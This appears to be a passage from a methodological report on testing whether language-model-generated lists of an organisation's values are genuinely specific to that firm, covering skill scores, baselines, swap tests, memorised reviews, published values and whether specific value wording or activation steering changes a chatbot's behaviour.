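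The usual forecasting formula has a perfect score in the denominator instead of a ceiling. Wheatcroft objects that even the best forecaster often cannot achieve a perfect score, because the observations that a forecast starts from contain errors. With a perfect score of 1, the skill in the example would be 0.06/0.54, or 0.11, and the model would be penalised for disagreement among employees. Wheatcroft would prefer to use the best attainable score but says that forecasters never know it. Evaluators of value lists can estimate it from split halves of the workforce, but the estimate may be wrong. The skill score would be 0.32 if the true ceiling were 0.65, and 0.21 if it were 0.75.

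Dividing by an uncertain number can also bias the skill score. Wheatcroft considers two forecasting systems that are equally accurate by construction, so the true skill is zero. With squared error as the measure, the expected skill score over N forecasts is 1 − N/(N − 2), which is −0.05 for 40 forecasts and −0.25 for ten. The bias for value lists may differ in size or direction, but the evaluator should still run the significance test on the paired differences, which don't have this bias, and use the skill score only to describe the result.

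Averaging the scores before dividing is also important. At an organisation where the baseline scores 0.60 and the ceiling is 0.62, one extra match gives a skill score of 5. If the other 39 organisations each had a skill score of 0.25, that one would raise the average to 0.37.

The noise ceiling is the score a perfect list could achieve, which may be higher than anyone could reach using only the information in the prompt. For a more practical reference, D'Ecclesiis and colleagues trained conventional statistical models on the same respondent information and the real answers. For general attitudes to AI, the best of these models predicted people's answers with a correlation of 0.52, compared with 0.37 to 0.40 for the language models. An evaluator with reports from many organisations could similarly train a simple model to predict employees' values from industry, country and size, excluding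 each organisation from the training data when predicting its values. This reference isn't a ceiling, because a generated list could beat it if the language model has other information about the firm. But if the simple model scores higher, the language model has failed to use even the basic facts well.

### Beating every baseline named in advance

Each of the three generic baselines rules out a different explanation for a good score. A generated list that beats only two of them might have scored well for the reason the third was meant to rule out, so the list should have to beat every baseline the evaluator named in advance.

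Running three tests normally calls for a correction, because each test adds another chance of a false positive. If an evaluator could declare success after beating any one of three baselines, and the tests were independent with a 5% error rate each, the chance of at least one false success would be 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. No correction is needed if the list must beat all three. If the list is really no better than, say, the no-name list, the evaluator can wrongly declare success only when that particular test gives a false positive, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring success in the other two tests cannot raise that chance. The overall p-value is the largest of the three. *Assessment of Diagnostic Competences With Standardized Patients Versus Virtual Patients*, a medical education study, follows the same logic for two tests that must both succeed, and reports only the one with the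 higher p-value.

The generated lists need to be tested against every baseline, not just the best-scoring one. Suppose the no-name list averages 0.45 in the forty-organisation example, slightly below the industry-average list. The margin over it is 0.07, but the differences vary more, with a standard deviation of 0.24. The interval then runs from −0.01 to 0.15, and the p-value is 0.07. The generated lists would beat the strongest baseline but fail against a weaker one, so they would fail overall.

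Requiring the generated list to beat every baseline makes it harder to pass when the list really is better. With 80% power against each of three baselines, the chance of passing all three tests is about 51% if the tests are independent. The chance is usually higher because the same generated lists appear in every comparison, but an evaluator with three baselines should still plan for more than the minimum number of organisations.

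Naming the baselines in advance stops anyone from dropping one that the list failed to beat. A weak extra baseline can't help the list pass, while a strong one makes the test more convincing. For example, the evaluator could add a baseline that combines two of the others. *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* points out that a blend of two simple weather forecasts is more accurate than either alone, and that people who verify forecasts had largely ignored this for decades.

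The exemption covers only the number of baselines. An evaluator who tries five prompts and reports the one with the largest margin has had five chances to succeed and needs to correct for that. The simplest corrections are to divide the 5% significance level by five, or to choose the prompt on one set of organisations and test it on another. Confidence intervals that readers will compare also need to be wider. Pohle and colleagues show that the usual intervals, which suit a single comparison, are much too narrow when a study reports many comparisons.

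### When there is only one organisation

A firm checking its own list has only one paired difference, which proves little and can't be used to estimate a standard deviation. In the example, if the generated lists were no better than the baseline on average and the differences still had a standard deviation of 0.15, at least a quarter of organisations would show an advantage of one match or more.

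The swap test, which compares a list's fit with its own employees and with other organisations' employees, provides a p-value even for one firm. Suppose that the evaluator has reports from 19 comparison organisations. If the list contains nothing specific to the firm and all 20 organisations are equally easy to match, the firm's own employees have a one in 20 chance of giving the highest score. In general,

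p = (1 + number of comparison organisations that score at least as high) / (1 + number of comparison organisations)

With 19 comparison organisations, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, and the list reaches it only by fitting its own employees best. If one comparison organisation ties or does better, the p-value rises to 0.10. The smallest possible p-value is 0.10 with nine comparison organisations and 0.01 with 99.

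But some organisations are easier to match than others, so it is better to score distinctive agreement. The evaluator can also reverse the test by having the model write lists for 19 other organisations and scoring all 20 lists against reports from this firm's employees. The smallest possible p-value is again 0.05. This version needs no employee reports from other organisations, so a small firm can use it, but the firm's list could still score highest because it is more conventional than the others. In both versions, the comparison organisations should come from the firm's own industry.

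The rank doesn't show how large the advantage is. To estimate that, the evaluator can compute the margin over each baseline and bootstrap the firm's employees, rebuilding their top ten values in every draw. Employees are the right unit because the claim concerns only this firm. The interval shows how much the margin depends on who answered the survey, but not whether the model would do as well elsewhere. The required margin must also be at least 0.10 rather than 0.05, because a single list of ten values can gain only whole matches, each worth 0.10.

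### From generic to organisation-specific

The table gives a verdict for the results from a set of organisations. It uses 95% intervals and, as in the example, a smallest margin of interest of 0.05. If two rows fit, the upper one applies. The forty-organisation example belongs in the fourth row if the intervals against the other two baselines also exclude zero.

| Verdict | Evidence | What to do |
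|---|---|---|
| Generic | The whole interval is below 0.05 against the most-frequent list or the no-name list | Use the baseline, or interview employees |
| Unresolved | The interval against at least one baseline includes both 0 and 0.05 | Add organisations, or report that the test could not decide |
| Industry-specific | The whole interval is above 0 against the most-frequent and no-name lists, but below 0.05 against the industry-average list | Describe the lists as typical of the industry |
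| Better than generic, by an uncertain amount | The whole interval is above 0 against every baseline, but not above 0.05 against all of them, or the swap test fails | Report the margin and the skill score, and treat the lists as drafts for employees to correct |
| Organisation-specific | The whole interval is above 0.05 against every baseline, and the lists pass a swap test within their own industries | Describe the lists as specific to their organisations |

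## When passing or failing the test misleads

A generated list can beat all three generic baselines simply because the model copied the organisation's website. The margin is real, since the website contains information that the baselines lack, but the model has added nothing to what the organisation already published.

### The published list as a competitor

A model with web search can look up an organisation's official values, and a model without it may remember them from training. To find out how much this matters, the evaluator can score the published list against the employee reports, using the same coding and list length as for the generated list. If the organisation publishes seven values, only the first seven on the generated list should count.

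Suppose employees at a bridge builder report ten values. The generated list matches five of them, the industry-average list matches three, and the list published on the firm's website also matches five. The generated list is specific to the firm but redundant, because a manager could have got an equally accurate list from the website. The tie doesn't show that the generated list is generic, because the published list contains information about the organisation and so is not a null model. The generated list has to beat the published one only if someone claims that the model discovered something new.

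The evaluator can also separately check the values that the model added to those on the website. If five of the model's seven values are on the website and the other two match nothing that employees report, both of its additions are wrong.

### Do official values match what employees report?

The published list may be easy to beat. A comparison of official values with employee reviews in MIT Sloan Management Review found no correlation within industries. It covered nine values, more than 500 large organisations and 1.2 million Glassdoor reviews. All nine correlations were very weak, and four were negative (collaboration, customer orientation, execution and diversity).

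This result concerns how favourably employees speak of a value, not whether they mention it. Companies that emphasise integrity don't get better reviews for it, but their employees might still mention it more often, even if only to complain, as at Wells Fargo. The published list could therefore do well on a test that counts every mention, so the evaluator has to compute its score rather than assume it will be low.

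Guiso and colleagues made a similar comparison with surveys instead of reviews. They matched 197 firms from the S&P 500 with employee surveys by the Great Place to Work Institute, a consultancy that ranks employers. They correlated whether a firm's website advertised a value with the average score its employees gave it on that value. For safety, for example, they used employees' agreement that their workplace was physically safe. The correlations were very small, and some were negative. Managers' scores were as unrelated to the websites as other employees' scores, so it is hard to attribute this to managers failing to pass the message on.

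Firms that spent more on research were more likely to advertise innovation on their websites, so the websites were not just noise. One explanation Guiso and colleagues consider is that firms choose what to advertise with outsiders in mind. A highly cooperative firm may leave cooperation off its website because customers don't care about it.

But the survey was poorly suited to detecting a match on particular values, because a firm's scores on all of them mostly reflected employees' overall opinion of it. Subtracting each firm's average across all the values would have made such a match easier to detect.

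Sapienza, Guiso and Zingales wrote in *The Value of Corporate Culture* (2015) that "proclaimed values appear irrelevant". They were referring to firms' performance, so the quote is not evidence that employees disagree with the official list.

### Employees who recite the official list

Employees asked about their organisation's values may recite the official ones from memory. If the model has also copied the official values, its list will match the employees' answers even though neither describes how people work. The list may also pass the swap test, because employees at each firm recite different official values.

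Employees probably don't always recite their company's values, since so few of the managers in Kellaway's parlour game recognised their own. But some firms drill their values into new recruits or include them in appraisals, and an evaluator can't tell from the answers alone whether employees are reciting.

Asking about values in two ways can reveal whether employees are reciting the published list. The evaluator asks a random half of the employees "What are this organisation's values?" and the other half "What do people here get promoted for, and what gets them into trouble?" Suppose the published list matches seven of the top ten values in the first group and three in the second. Much of the agreement in the first group was then probably recitation, and the second group's answers are the better reference for judging every list. A small gap is reassuring, although employees worried about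 anonymity might repeat the official values in both groups.

### Reviews that the model has already read

Job-site reviews are public, so a model may have been trained on them. If the evaluator then uses the same reviews as the employee reports, the model may score well by repeating what was in its training data. An accurate summary of thousands of reviews still contains information about the firm. But the score won't predict how well the model would do at a firm with 12 reviews, or whether its answers would match the views of employees who never write any.

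Telling the model to ignore what it has read is not enough. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) cites research in which instructions to disregard everything after a certain date only partly suppressed later facts. Its benchmark instead asks models to estimate economic statistics before their official release, so the models cannot have memorised them. An evaluator can similarly save the generated list before surveying the employees. Reviews posted after the model's training ended are a cheaper substitute for the survey. Hiding the firm's name would also limit recall, but the name's effect is part of what the evaluator wants to measure.

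If old reviews are the only data available, the evaluator can at least check whether the result depends on the model recalling them. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) distinguishes between a model having absorbed an outcome during training and using that memory in its forecasts. The evaluator can adapt this idea by asking the model in a separate conversation about each firm's reviews, such as the average rating or the most common complaint, and allowing "unknown" as an answer. If the generated lists beat the baselines only at firms whose reviews the model can describe, the margin probably comes from recall. Firms with many reviews are also better known in other ways, so this comparison should be between firms of similar size.

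### Common values that an organisation holds strongly

An accurate list can also fail the test. Suppose that the staff of an accounting firm would give up a large client rather than sign misleading accounts. A generated list that starts with integrity correctly identifies the firm's most important value. But integrity is popular enough to be on the most-frequent list too, so the match adds nothing to the generated list's margin over that list.

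Ratings can show whether a common value is unusually strong. In the published ratings for the Organizational Culture Profile, respect for the individual's rights averages 73.4 out of 100. If employees at one firm rate it at 90, the firm may be distinctive in how strongly it holds a value that is on everyone's list. To capture this, the model must also provide ratings.

A high rating may also be a sign of general contentment. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2013), in an earlier version of their published article, call this a halo effect: employees who are well paid may give rosier answers to every question. To correct for it, they controlled for answers to statements with little connection to integrity, such as "This is a physically safe place to work". An evaluator of value lists can use the average of all the other values. If those are 15 points above their usual level at this firm, only about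 two of the 17 extra points for respect are particular to respect. If the others are at their usual level, all 17 are. (The safety statement would be a bad control for a bridge builder, where safety may be one of the values in question.)

### Departments that disagree

An organisation's average ratings can differ from those of everyone who works there. Suppose a firm has 60 engineers, who rate caution at 80 and speed at 40, and 60 salespeople, who rate caution at 40 and speed at 80. The firm's average is 60 for both. A generated list that puts caution near the top is right about the engineers, who are half the staff, but it gets little credit when compared with the average.

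The noise ceiling doesn't reveal this problem. Two random halves of the workforce each contain about 30 engineers and 30 salespeople, so both average about 60 on each value and agree closely. To find it, the evaluator also needs to split the staff by department, site or seniority. If two departments agree much less than two random groups of the same size do, it is best to score the generated list against each department separately.

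Evaluators should also check results by seniority, because models have probably read a great deal of what executives say. Li, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Corporate Culture Using Generative AI*, used a language model to extract statements about culture from 243,000 earnings calls and 5.3 million employee reviews. Managers put innovation and adaptability among the most important types of culture, along with a focus on people and on performance. Employees put collaboration and a focus on people first. A generated list that leads with innovation might therefore fail when tested against the staff as a whole but do well against the managers. The evaluator should label such a list as a specific description of what the managers think.

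### The same value, practised differently

MIT Sloan Management Review criticises the drug supplier McKesson for a list of values that would suit an airline or a bank just as well: integrity, customer-first, excellence, respect and accountability. A model that produced those five values for McKesson should fail the test because they are not distinctive. But they are too general for that failure to show whether McKesson treats its customers as an airline does.

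The coding step can hide a difference that the original text contains. A coder would probably file both Alaska Airlines' advice about kindness and McKinsey's guideline to "build client capabilities to sustain improvement" under customer service. Coders may also misread a firm's internal jargon. At McKinsey, "follow the top management approach" means thinking about a problem for the client's whole organisation instead of one division. A coder who saw only the phrase might file it under hierarchy, and a correct entry on a generated list would then count as a miss.

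To check for this, the evaluator can run a second test on behaviour. For a value such as customer service, the model writes one sentence about how people at the firm practise it, and does the same for three competitors. The sentences should not include product names or slogans that identify the firm. Employees read the four sentences without company names and choose the one that best describes their workplace. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. If 60% choose their own firm's sentence, the model's description contained information about the firm that the coding had discarded.

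However, concrete detail is not always distinctive. In 1983, organisational researchers described a "uniqueness paradox" in which the stories that members tell to show that their institution is unique are often told at other institutions too. They found seven types of story that occurred in almost identical form in a wide variety of organisations. A model could easily write such a story, say about a founder who drove through the night to deliver an order, and employees might accept it as typical of their firm. The evaluator should therefore also ask for stories with the no-name prompt, and show the generated story, with names removed, to employees of other firms. If they say that people tell much the same story where they work, the story is generic.

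MIT Sloan Management Review warns that adding "relentless" or "ferocious" to a value makes it no more distinctive. Netflix's approach is more promising. The company acknowledges that integrity, respect and collaboration matter, then concentrates on five values that set it apart, such as letting employees make decisions independently.

### Does specific wording change an AI system's behaviour?

The test result may also mislead a firm that wants the list for a chatbot's instructions, because a specific list may have no more effect on the chatbot than a generic one.

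Written principles have little effect where a model already acts in line with them. *MedConstBench* (2026) tested ten models on medical dilemmas under four constitutions, which are written sets of principles for a model to follow. Scores for beneficence (acting for the patient's good) were already close to the maximum and barely changed under any constitution. Scores for autonomy and justice started lower and changed the most. Integrity is probably similar to beneficence, since small models mostly complied with it without being told to.

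More specific wording can matter when it adds concrete guidance. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes an experiment by Kundu and colleagues in which a model trained on one general principle, roughly to do what is good for humanity, behaved quite well, though more detailed principles gave better control over the behaviours they covered.

Lyu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Specific Constitutional AI*, compared general and specific wordings of principles for a small mental-health chatbot. The general wording was to "ensure access to critical resources", while the specific wording was to include crisis resources and named a suicide hotline. On 100 queries, the model averaged 13.7 out of 50 without any principles, 18.3 after training on the general ones and 24.1 after training on the specific ones. Replacing two of the four specific principles with general ones lowered the score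 to 19.5.

Some of that gain was almost guaranteed, because the graders awarded points for providing crisis resources. The principles were also specific to mental health rather than to one clinic, so the experiment is evidence for detailed wording, not organisation-specific wording. Lyu and colleagues trained the model on the principles, which may have a different effect from putting them in a prompt.

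Detailed guidance about one institution can also work, though not reliably. In Weller and Barkett's experiment, spelling out the court's decision weights raised the worst-matched model's similarity to about 0.70, while spelling out the lender's weights had little effect. A set of weights also contains much more information than a list of value names.

### Steering a model towards one value at a time

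The November 2026 *VIAS* study by Mittal and colleagues looked inside models for separate directions for the 21 PROTECT values. It used activation steering, in which researchers add a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it writes to push it towards some behaviour. The vector for a value is the average of the activations over responses that comply with the value, minus the average over responses that violate it. If the vectors for innovation and confidentiality point the same way, pushing the model towards one also pushes it towards the other.

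In the usual construction, one response to a workplace dilemma follows all the relevant values and the other violates all of them. The resulting vectors were very similar, with average cosine similarities between 0.91 and 0.94 in the three models tested.

Mittal and colleagues then tried to isolate each value. They generated one response from a prompt listing all the relevant values and another from a prompt that left one out. They kept the pair only if a judge model found that the first response complied with that value and the second did not, and that both complied with at least half of the others. This left between 384 and 803 of roughly 2,965 pairs per model. In the table, overlap is the average cosine similarity between two values' vectors, ignoring its sign.

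| Model | Overlap, usual construction | Overlap, new construction | Change in target value relative to other values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.94 | 0.09 | −0.53 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.91 | 0.10 | −0.14 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The last column shows the results of a test of whether the new vectors could control each value independently. The researchers steered each model towards one value, then divided the average change in compliance with that value by the average size of the change in the others. A figure above 1 would mean the intended value changed more than the others did on average. None of the models reached 1, and for two of them compliance with the intended value fell on average. Less overlap between the vectors did not let the researchers adjust one value at a time.

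Mittal and colleagues warn against concluding that integrity and innovation mean the same thing, to people or to the model, because the usual way of constructing the vectors can use the same pair of responses for several values. This overlap is only part of the explanation, since vectors from scenarios written separately for each value also lined up with a general difference between complying and violating.

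One would also expect some overlap from people. *Steering Geometry* (2026) points out that people who value achievement are more likely to value power as well. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026), steering models along one of two cultural dimensions also moved them along the other, and the two dimensions correlate at 0.47 across countries in real survey data.

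The *VIAS* study does not show that written values are useless either. Naming the relevant values in the prompt raised the share of dilemmas in which the response complied with all of them from 60.8% to 67.4% for Qwen and from 63.9% to 72.1% for Mistral, though it lowered Phi's from 61.6% to 60.5%. Combining the prompt with the new steering vectors gave 69.6% for Qwen, 75.2% for Mistral and 72.6% for Phi, but the improvement over the prompt alone was not statistically significant for Qwen or Mistral. All three models are small, and compliance is hard to judge, as two human annotators who labelled a sample of the responses reached a kappa of only 0.25.

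The study gives a reason to doubt that making one word in a value list more accurate will change a chatbot's behaviour in just that respect. The evidence is indirect because every value in PROTECT is generic, and the researchers did not compare a generic list with one written for a particular firm.

A firm can make that comparison itself by giving the same model a set of dilemmas in which two of the firm's values conflict, such as whether to delay a bridge inspection to save a client money. The model answers each dilemma under four system prompts: one with no values, one with the industry-average list, one with the firm's specific list, and one with a competitor's equally detailed list. Employees who don't know which prompt produced which answer then choose the answer that best fits how their firm would act. If they choose the specific list's answers no more often than the industry-average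 list's, the specific list has no practical advantage in that chatbot. If the competitor's list does as well as the firm's own, the benefit came from giving the model more detail, not from describing this firm.
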